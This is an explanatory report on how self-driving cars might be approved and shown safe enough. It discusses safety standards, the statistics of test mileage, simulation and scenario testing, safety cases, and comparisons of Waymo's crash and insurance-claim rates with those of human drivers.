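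But prior approval doesn't fully explain aviation's safety record. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* names the lessons investigators draw from each crash as one reason flying has become so safe. Those lessons, like recalls, come after harm. Airliners also have trained pilots on board and controllers who keep other aircraft away, while a robotaxi shares the street with children and delivery vans. And engineers can write down most of what a flight-control program should do and test it against each requirement. Nobody has a complete written definition of what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train self-driving software on examples.

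The Boeing 737 MAX shows that approval can also fail. Boeing fitted the aircraft with software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a House committee found that this arrangement created conflicts of interest and that Boeing withheld crucial information about the software.

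The FAA's certificate did not protect those passengers, as opponents of prior approval can fairly say. But the agency had relied on the manufacturer's staff and information, so the process was more like self-certification. Independent approval of cars would need engineers who do not work for the carmaker and can examine its data directly. Cummings doubted in 2016 that NHTSA or any other agency had enough such engineers, and in 2023, after working at NHTSA, still found federal and state transport departments short of them. European type approval has a related weakness, because manufacturers pay the organisations that test their cars.

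### What the car would have to pass

RAND (2017) raised the most difficult practical objection, which is that nobody has a proven test to use before the cars are widespread. NHTSA has since acknowledged that its available methods cannot conclusively establish a car's safety. Cummings replies that the agency had about 15 years to develop better ones. That criticism is fair, but there is still no proven test.

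Her own two-stage test would cover only part of driving. A car might recognise every object correctly and still make a bad decision. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi chose a workable path for a left turn, then wrongly predicted what an oncoming car would do and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it.

One answer is to test for basic competence without claiming to prove safety. Supporters of early deployment often point out that human drivers get a licence after a short test. The engineer Henry Liu has proposed a driving test for self-driving cars. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find it easy to pass. If he is right, the test would cause little delay and could still keep an incompetent developer off the road. Passing it would be weak evidence that a car was safer than a person.

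Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, suggests judging the company instead. Smith considers a company's trustworthiness the best available proxy for safety, because proving safety directly takes millions of miles of real driving. A trustworthy company would explain what it is doing and why it believes this is reasonably safe, and would provide data that others could verify, including on its failures. But officials can misjudge a company too. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that state regulators approved round-the-clock commercial service by Cruise in August 2023, less than two months before the crash that Cruise misrepresented.

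The main argument for early deployment is that people die when safer cars arrive late. Brooks answers that carmakers have resisted or sought to delay rules on automatic emergency braking, speeding and drunk driving, which could save lives sooner. This casts doubt on the industry's sense of urgency but does not address the deaths caused by delay. Koopman's answer is more relevant. Mercedes-Benz launched a Level 3 system in Europe before the United States, which he attributes to a United Nations regulation that let the company obtain approval first and gave it confidence to proceed. The example has limits, since large driverless taxi services grew up in the United States without such a rule.

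### Permission in stages

A more moderate proposal would require approval in stages instead of one decisive test. In 2019 Jason Levine, then director of the Center for Auto Safety, described a version in Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*. A developer would apply for permission at each stage, within set places, speeds and conditions. Independent experts, funded by application fees, would review its simulations and test plans before it could begin road tests. Levine acknowledged that no performance standards for these cars existed, and offered the scheme for use until they did.

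An article in Scientific American adds duties that would continue after launch. Companies would have to report near misses as well as crashes, submit to audits of their safety management systems, and keep their cars from operating wherever the companies had not shown them to be safe. State or federal regulators would review and approve the safety case before deployment.

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed a fuller scheme in January 2022. A vehicle would first need technical approval, either under international rules or through a British process requiring equivalent safety. A government authority would then decide whether it could drive safely and lawfully without a human watching the road. A named company would have to submit a safety case and take responsibility for the vehicle afterwards. A regulator would collect data on cars in use and could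 fine the company, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The Commissions also proposed criminal offences for companies that concealed safety information, and recommended against shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. The Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 follows much of this plan.

Approving cars in stages reduces the harm from delay, because some cars can carry passengers while the company gathers evidence. It also limits the damage if an early judgement is wrong. Kalra and Groves would object that small fleets improve slowly, and a cautious authority could keep a safe car at an early stage for years. But the authority can respond to a problem without banning the car. After one of Pony.ai's driverless cars hit a road sign in California in October 2021, NHTSA accepted the company's software fix as sufficient. California was stricter and required a safety driver when it reinstated the company's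 permit in 2022.

California has used staged permits for years, and most of Waymo's rides still take place there, so such permits need not prevent a driverless service from growing. California's permits are a weaker safeguard than the British proposal, though. Koopman complained in 2023 that the state did not require developers to follow any industry safety standard, even for road tests.

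## How safe is safe enough, and can it be shown in advance

An authority that approves self-driving cars, whether in one step or in stages, needs a standard and a way to tell whether a car meets it. So does a company that certifies its own cars. There are several candidate standards, and a car can meet one and fail another.

### The candidate standards

The simplest standard is that a self-driving car should be safer than the average driver. A regulator divides the car's crashes, injuries or deaths by the miles it has driven and compares the result with the rate for all human drivers. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a sober and attentive adult is probably safer than the average.

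Positive risk balance is a more careful version of the same comparison. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), it usually means a lower death rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. A national death rate is too crude a benchmark. If a robotaxi works only on city streets, regulators should compare it with people driving on those streets. They should also check injuries and whether pedestrians bear more of the risk.

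Under the competent and careful driver standard, an ADS must drive at least as well as a skilled, attentive person would in the same conditions, so drunk drivers don't lower the standard. But this driver is hypothetical and has no recorded crash rate. Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria, which manufacturers would need to certify their cars and the agency would need to check them.

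Freedom from unreasonable risk means that some risk will remain but must be tolerable. The phrase does not specify how much is tolerable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists ways to decide, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that United Nations and European rules merge freedom from unreasonable risk with the standard of a competent and careful driver, by treating a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with such a driver.

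Nolte and colleagues also found that German rules contradict themselves. One passage forbids driverless cars from endangering life at all, which would mean they couldn't drive if officials took it literally. Another allows the ordinary risk of local traffic, and a third says the cars should be safer than human drivers.

### A child behind a parked car

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 40 feet ahead of an approaching car. The speeds and reaction times below are invented, and every car brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity.

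- An average driver is travelling at 25 miles per hour and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The car covers 55 feet in that time, so it hits the child at full speed.
- An automated car is also travelling at 25 miles per hour but reacts in half a second. It hits the child at about 13 miles per hour.
- A careful driver has noticed that the van blocks the view and has slowed to 15 miles per hour. This driver takes a second to react and stops about 7 feet short of the child.

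| Standard | Verdict on the automated car |
|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | Does better here, since it hits the child at about half the speed |
| Positive risk balance | Depends on its whole record in comparable places and on how the risk falls on pedestrians |
| Competent and careful driver | Fails, because a careful driver would have stopped |
| Freedom from unreasonable risk | Fails if the careful driver sets the limit; otherwise depends on whether slowing down was worth the delay |

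Conversely, a car might match the careful driver in every situation regulators thought to test, yet crash more often than the average driver because of situations they did not think of.

If the child had stepped out only 10 feet ahead, the careful driver would have hit the child too. A car could avoid that crash by crawling past every parked vehicle, but it would then obstruct traffic. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) concludes that a good system may sometimes acceptably crash, because allowing for other people's unreasonable behaviour means compromising between risk and progress. Whoever writes the test has to decide how much risk to accept in that compromise.

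### How many test miles would be enough

The most obvious way to check a car's safety is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far it would have to drive.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. For a tester to have confidence C that the car's death rate is no higher than F, a car with that rate must have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through the test without a death:

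(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least that safe, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in six weeks, but putting that many on the road would be more like a launch than a test.

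This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The human death rate has also changed. At the rate for the first half of 2026, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance required without a death would be about 294 million miles. Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far without a human driver, but they did so while carrying the public.

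A successful test would show only that the car was probably no worse than the average driver. Showing that it was better would take much longer. Suppose the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 43 with the car. Chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is barely large enough to be convincing, and the test would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock estimate that an 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

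The test distance needed grows very quickly as the improvement shrinks. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate, and by the same formula a 10% improvement would take about 51 billion. Kalra and Groves modelled early release at a 10% improvement, so no test drive could confirm that a car had reached their threshold before it went on sale.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so a fleet can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a fleet's injury rate was no worse than human drivers', and that detecting a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles. But a good injury record does not guarantee a low death rate. An ADS might avoid most minor collisions by braking quickly, yet occasionally fail to recognise something and hit it at full speed.

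### Why each software change reopens the question

Strictly speaking, test miles are evidence only about the software version that drove them. If a company with 100 test cars changed its software every month, each version would cover about 1.8 million miles, less than 1% of the 275 million needed.

Companies keep some of the earlier evidence after an update. If engineers change only how the car chooses a route, its record of detecting pedestrians should still be relevant. But the company then has to show that the change did not affect anything else, which mileage alone cannot prove. This is especially hard for software trained on examples, because new training may make it better at recognising cyclists but worse at recognising something else.

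### Scenario and track tests

Scenario testing replaces most of the uneventful miles with situations that are likely to cause trouble. PEGASUS, a German project, developed one influential method for Level 3 systems between 2016 and 2019. *New approaches for automated vehicles certification* (Galassi and Lagrange, 2020), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the method.

Engineers first derive safety requirements from laws and standards. They build a database of scenarios, using expert knowledge and recorded traffic, and check whether the recordings contain situations they missed. Each scenario has variables that can take a range of values. For the child behind the van, these might include the car's speed, the child's speed, the distance between them and the light level. Engineers then choose specific values, run the tests in simulation, on a track or on the road,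 and use the results to look for harder cases.

Ten values for each of six variables would produce a million versions of one scenario. Simulation can run very many of them, and a single unexplained failure may be enough to keep a car off the road. A pass is less informative because it covers only the scenarios in the database. To turn passes into a crash rate, engineers would also need to know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic.

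PEGASUS assumed that ordinary driving contributes little to the approval decision. That seems right for a mature system, but the Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of a bus failed in a fairly ordinary situation.

Track tests use a real car with real brakes and sensors, usually with dummies in place of people. They can show the car's stopping distance on wet asphalt, or whether its laser sensor detects a child-sized dummy at night. But they are slow and repeatable only within limits, and the dummies don't reproduce the way a pedestrian might suddenly turn back halfway across the road. Galassi and Lagrange concluded that physical tests alone could not cover the variety of real driving.

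Mobileye, an Israeli developer of driving systems, proposed using a mathematical proof to avoid much of this testing. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model defines which commands keep a car in a safe state, and the software must reject all others. Mobileye argued that such a proof would ensure that the car's planning software never caused a crash. But the proof relies on accurate information about the car's surroundings. If the sensors miss a child in the street, the car may hit the child even though the software followed the model's rules.

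### Simulation and rare events

Even huge collections of driving data contain few crashes, so a simulator that copied normal traffic would also need an enormous number of miles to estimate crash rates. Researchers therefore make dangerous events more common in simulation. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulator from the University of Michigan in which drivers may suddenly run red lights or pedestrians may step into the road. The software adjusts how often these events occur as the traffic changes, and the paper reports that this speeds up estimates of crash rates by 1,000 to 100,000 times.

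If the simulator makes drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as they do in reality, the estimate has to correct for this by counting each resulting crash as one thousandth of a crash. A mistake about how often drivers really run red lights would therefore carry over into the final crash rate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) explains how researchers set the frequency of human errors in a simulated driving test. They estimate how much each error contributes to each type of crash, then adjust the error frequencies until the simulated crashes match real statistics. They assume that doubling an error's frequency doubles the crashes it causes. This is only approximately true for small changes, so they repeat the adjustment several times.

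*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in simulated ordinary traffic, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. Some agreement is expected from a simulator tuned to crash statistics. The total could also be right even if simulated people react unrealistically to an automated car. The comparison covers all crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

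*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a simulator that uses real crashes resembling the current scene to guide the simulated road users. It models a crash in stages, from what someone intends to do, through noticing the danger and reacting, to the impact. This should produce more believable crashes than steering another vehicle into the self-driving car, though it could still miss crashes unlike any on record.

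Engineers can check a simulator directly, by comparing the simulated conditions with real measurements, or indirectly, by comparing how the system performs in simulated and real conditions. An indirect check might test whether the system misses the same objects in both. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which deals with artificial rain in tests of car sensors, explains this distinction. The indirect check matters more for approval, because simulated rain that looks realistic to a person may affect a laser sensor quite differently from real rain.

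Few researchers have traced such differences through to the test result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. Only 61 used more than one of four kinds of measurement: what the sensors perceive, how the vehicle moves, how the ADS behaves and whether the outcome is safe. Only three used all four. In 188 studies, the researchers reported no public code, data or other test material.

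Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend running the same tests in simulation and physically, then reporting every combination of pass and fail. Overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose engineers run 1,000 tests both ways, with these invented results:

| | Passes physical test | Fails physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes simulation | 940 | 10 |
| Fails simulation | 30 | 20 |

Simulation and physical testing agree 96% of the time, but the simulation misses ten of the physical failures, a third of the total. These misses are dangerous because they give the company false confidence, while the 30 false alarms mainly waste engineers' time.

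### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two international standards address different reasons a car might hit a child. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a processor that freezes. ISO 21448 covers cases in which everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. For example, the designers may not have required the car to slow down beside parked vans, or its camera may be unable to pick out a child against low sun.

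Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is exposed to it and whether a driver could control it. Higher ratings require stricter design and testing. A driverless car can't rely on a driver to take control, so it needs backup systems that can bring it to a safe stop. Engineers can test these systems by disconnecting a sensor or cutting the power.

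Under ISO 21448, engineers look for conditions that could reveal a weakness in the design, then improve the car or restrict where it operates. They also search for dangerous situations they have not identified. This approach is more relevant to most driving decisions, but nobody can count the situations they have missed.

Regulators sometimes confuse design weaknesses with electronic faults. Nolte and colleagues criticise a German rule that limits how closely an automated car may cut in front of others at a junction. A developer can justify departing from this limit by following ISO 26262, which covers electronic faults, even though a poor choice of gap is a design weakness. A company could therefore satisfy that part of the rule without producing good evidence about how its car drives.

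### A safety case under UL 4600

UL 4600 brings these kinds of evidence together in an argument called a safety case. It lists subjects that the developer must address and requires an independent assessment of the argument, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a standard driving test. Engineers also look for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim if true.

Here is an invented fragment of a safety argument about a child stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The main claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk to such a child within its operational design domain. The supporting argument is that the car slows down where its view is blocked, detects the child quickly and can still brake if a component fails.

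| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes parked vehicles no faster than a careful driver would | Road logs and 100,000 simulated variations, compared with speeds chosen by trained drivers | The trained drivers slowed down more than usual because they knew researchers were watching |
| It detects a child within 0.3 seconds of the child becoming visible | Track tests with dummies, by day, at night and in rain | All the dummies were standing, so the tests say little about a child on a scooter |
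| It can still brake after any single electronic failure | Analysis under ISO 26262 and tests with disconnected parts | The main and backup brakes share a power supply |
| The simulation gives the same verdicts as the track | 500 matched pairs of tests | The pairs left out wet roads |

An independent assessor who noticed the gap in the dummy tests could ask for new tests with a scooter. The company could limit the car's speed near schools and playgrounds until it had run them. After launch, engineers could measure how quickly the car detects real children and reopen the case if detection took longer than 0.3 seconds.

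A safety case lets others challenge the reasoning, but it can be a tidy argument based on weak evidence. The people who write it may not think of the objection that would defeat it, and they have an incentive to stop looking. Consumer Reports and Michael Brooks therefore want someone independent to evaluate it. Even a rigorous evaluator would need to know how much risk counts as unreasonable.

There is no agreed way to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. Waymo (2025) acknowledged this lack of consensus in the industry and published twelve criteria that it uses itself. The United Nations rules of 2026 rely more on safety cases, company processes and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs.

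### What would settle the dispute

Which standard to use depends on how people weigh the total number of deaths against reckless driving and an unfair distribution of risk, so more data would not settle it. Legislators have to make that choice, and someone then has to turn it into measurable requirements, such as how fast a careful driver would pass a parked van.

Whether pre-launch evidence can be trusted is a factual question that companies could help answer by publishing predictions. Before starting service in a new city, a company would state the injury rate it expected and release the test results behind that figure. Outsiders could then compare the predicted rate with the actual one.

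Suppose a company predicted that its cars would have 80% fewer injuries than human drivers. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's paper, human drivers would have about eight reported injuries over 10 million miles, so the company would be predicting between one and two. Six injuries would cast serious doubt on its method. If predictions from several companies proved accurate across different cities and software versions, an authority would have good reason to rely on similar evidence when approving the next car.

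A company can make a reasonable case before launch that its car will kill fewer people than human drivers do, but it can't demonstrate this by test-driving, because deaths are so rare that it would take too long. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot services before wide release, with regulators revising the rules as evidence came in.

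## What the crash record shows

Waymo's driverless cars have covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of people driving in the same cities. In each of the main comparisons, the cars crashed much less often. The estimated reduction ranges from about two thirds to more than nine tenths, depending on which crashes the researchers count and which human drivers they choose for comparison.

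### How researchers build a human benchmark

A human benchmark is the rate at which people crash in conditions like those the driverless cars face. Researchers usually divide the number of crashes in police records by official estimates of how far people drove. They then have to correct for several differences between the two sets of data.

Researchers comparing robotaxis with human drivers adjust for location because crash rates vary between cities and between districts of the same city. Waymo starts with human crash rates for the counties where it operates, then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Researchers also match the type of road. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis work.

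Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, while people drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Robotaxi companies count each of their own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. A fleet that drove as safely as people would look nearly twice as dangerous if it were compared with 1.9.

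Robotaxi companies must report even small collisions to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report theirs to the police. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries, so researchers can correct the human injury-crash rate by dividing it by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Alternatively, they can discard robotaxi crashes too minor for a person to report, or count only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag inflates.

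Finally, researchers choose which outcome to compare, from minor collisions to deaths. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public safety page to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). A company could choose outcomes that make its cars look safer, but Waymo still publishes its rates for minor crashes as downloadable data.

### Crash types and insurance claims

A team at Waymo examined 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Compared with human benchmarks, the cars had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an inflated airbag, and with a suspected serious injury or death. Among the eleven crash types studied, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence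 interval, 87% to 99%).

The reinsurance company Swiss Re studied a different measure with Waymo, claims by other people for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars led to nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles. These rates were 88% and 92% lower than those for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have generated about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance.

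Some of that gap might exist because Waymo's cars are newer than most, so the Swiss Re researchers also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions hardly changed, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injury.

Liability claims reflect responsibility better than collision counts do, because an insurer can refuse to pay if its customer did nothing wrong. But with only two injury claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

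### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those in which a human was driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. That left 736 incidents with a usable description.

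The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%). Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, 64 of them with no human driver. The researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, a cautious choice that worked against Waymo.

The calculation is short:

Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles

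Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

Reduction: 1 − (1.28 ÷ 4.06) = 0.68, or 68%

Chance affects a count as small as 64. If crashes happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution and typically varies by about the square root of its average, or about 8 here. A fleet with the same underlying risk might easily have had 56 or 72 crashes. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Chance hardly affects the human count because it is so large, so Waymo's crash rate was probably between 60% and 76% lower than the human rate.

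This interval does not allow for mistakes in judging which crashes were reportable, but such mistakes would have to be very large to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. The researchers dismissed 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and they would have to be wrong about roughly 139 of them (45%) to close that gap.

The results varied considerably by city. The intervals below use the same Poisson method.

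| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | 87% lower to 274% higher |

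Austin's result is almost meaningless, because Waymo had driven only about half a million miles there. San Francisco's matters more. The cars there did better than human drivers, but by much less than in Phoenix, and the true difference could be small.

Waymo also did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than human drivers did, and people there have fewer reported crashes per mile, but this has little effect on the overall figure. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

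### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer with an inflated airbag, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. In absolute numbers, they had about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's comparison of injury crashes by type includes these:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
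|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end collisions fell the least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car stopped at a light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the Institute's smaller sample, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in two and were rear-ended in 13.

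The Institute found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into human-driven ones, though there was too little evidence to rule out no difference. This tendency is the opposite of what critics might suspect, which is that robotaxis brake unexpectedly and cause people to hit them.

The Institute counted only three reportable Waymo crashes involving cyclists. That rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the margin of error was very wide. Waymo's later, larger record has nine injury crashes involving cyclists instead of an expected 65, which is much stronger evidence of an improvement.

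San Francisco shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. The Institute's study found a smaller reduction there than anywhere else except Austin, yet Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest in any city. The Institute counted all reportable crashes rather than only those with injuries, but the human benchmarks also differ greatly. Waymo estimates that people in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the Institute's figure of 1.27.

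Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the 1.27 figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The Institute used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo used a smaller area and gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Waymo's method fits its service better but involves more modelling.

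A harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate across all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, with the Institute's human rate of 1.49, without correcting for unreported crashes. The periods and cities don't match exactly, and Waymo's count includes minor injuries that people might not report. Even so, Waymo's rate is 55% lower, and in San Francisco alone it would be 47% lower. The choice of benchmark therefore changes the size of Waymo's advantage but does not remove it.

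### Objections to the comparisons

Waymo employees wrote the 56.7-million-mile study and helped write the insurance study, and the company had an interest in the results of both. Waymo replies that peer-reviewed journals published its methods and that anyone can repeat the calculations with public data. The Institute's work is a valuable check because its researchers selected the crashes and benchmark themselves.

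However, the Institute still relied on Waymo for the mileage and for descriptions of each crash. Its study also covers almost the same driving as Waymo's 56.7-million-mile study, and Waymo's latest total includes all of that driving. These studies are therefore different analyses of one record rather than independent confirmations. Researchers from both organisations also helped write the *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), which sets out good practice for comparing automated and human driving.

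None of these crash rates covers freeways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the Institute's study, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data as well. That made the comparison fair but left out roads where 22% of reported human crashes occurred. Waymo still compares only surface streets, because it has driven relatively few freeway miles. California therefore could not have learned from Waymo's safety record whether the cars would cope with construction zones on freeways.

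Empty cars make it harder to compare Waymo's injury rates with those of human-driven cars, which always contain at least one person who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the Institute's reportable crashes, 31 were empty. When the Waymo was empty, 81% of crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was in it.

If the empty cars had carried people and their crashes had caused injuries at the same rate as those of occupied cars, there would have been about eight more crashes with an injury or an unknown outcome, for a total of 29. This rough adjustment reduces Waymo's advantage on that measure from 75% to 66%. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often automated and human crashes cause injuries. That estimate concerns the severity of crashes, so it does not explain why Waymo has fewer of them.

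Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%. It adds that having fewer people at risk is a real benefit. That is true for each mile, but robotaxis may drive more miles than the cars they replace. If a robotaxi drove two miles for every human mile it replaced, an 82% lower injury rate would mean 64% fewer injury crashes. If it replaced a train journey, it would add some risk.

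All these studies compare self-driving cars with the average driver, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate does not make a car "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

If drunk and distracted driving accounted for half of human crashes and none of the miles, which is an extreme assumption, excluding it would cut the human crash rate in the Institute's study from 4.06 to 2.03. Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower. This does not show that Waymo's cars meet the standard of a competent and careful driver.

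Some people also object that Waymo's totals include crashes that other drivers caused. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report that a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) gives Waymo's account of a crash in Los Angeles the following month, in which a car struck a woman pushing a cart across the street and then swerved into a Waymo.

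Counting such crashes is fair because researchers treat human drivers the same way. The Institute's researchers thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. But they based that judgement on Waymo's own descriptions.

### What the record can show about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a reliable comparison, but its figures do set an upper limit. In 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo reports 55 fewer. That leaves about three, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, so no more than three of the crashes in Waymo's count were fatal. The count may be missing some recent crashes, since Waymo waits for a police report before adding a crash to this category.

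At least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist and left the scene. Public accounts attribute both crashes to people rather than to the Waymos.

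Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers' vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles:

4,895 ÷ 221,992 million × 271.3 million ≈ 6

The difference between two or three fatal crashes and the expected six could be luck. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. Comparing the number of fatal crashes that Waymo's cars caused, apparently zero, with the expected six would also be wrong, because other people caused many of the human drivers' fatal crashes too.

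The expected number is uncertain. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that the rate of involvement in fatal crashes was 7.5 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, and 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays. Robotaxis may do more night driving than most people, and if so, the expected number for Waymo would be higher than six.

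The evidence on serious injuries and deaths combined is much stronger. There were three such crashes instead of the expected 58, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. This makes a high death rate less likely but does not rule it out.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software avoids common mistakes that kill people. But human drivers caused these crashes, so the simulations could not reveal mistakes that only software would make.

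More driving should help settle the question. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace it would reach 540 million in late 2027. Human drivers would have about 12 fatal crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been in five or fewer, that would be good evidence that they are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers.

### What the record shows about other companies

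The lower crash and claim rates apply only to Waymo, on surface streets in the metropolitan areas where it has driven enough miles for a comparison. Other American operators, including Zoox and Tesla, have not published enough mileage data for the same comparison. IIHS noted in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that this makes it impossible to know how common their crashes are.

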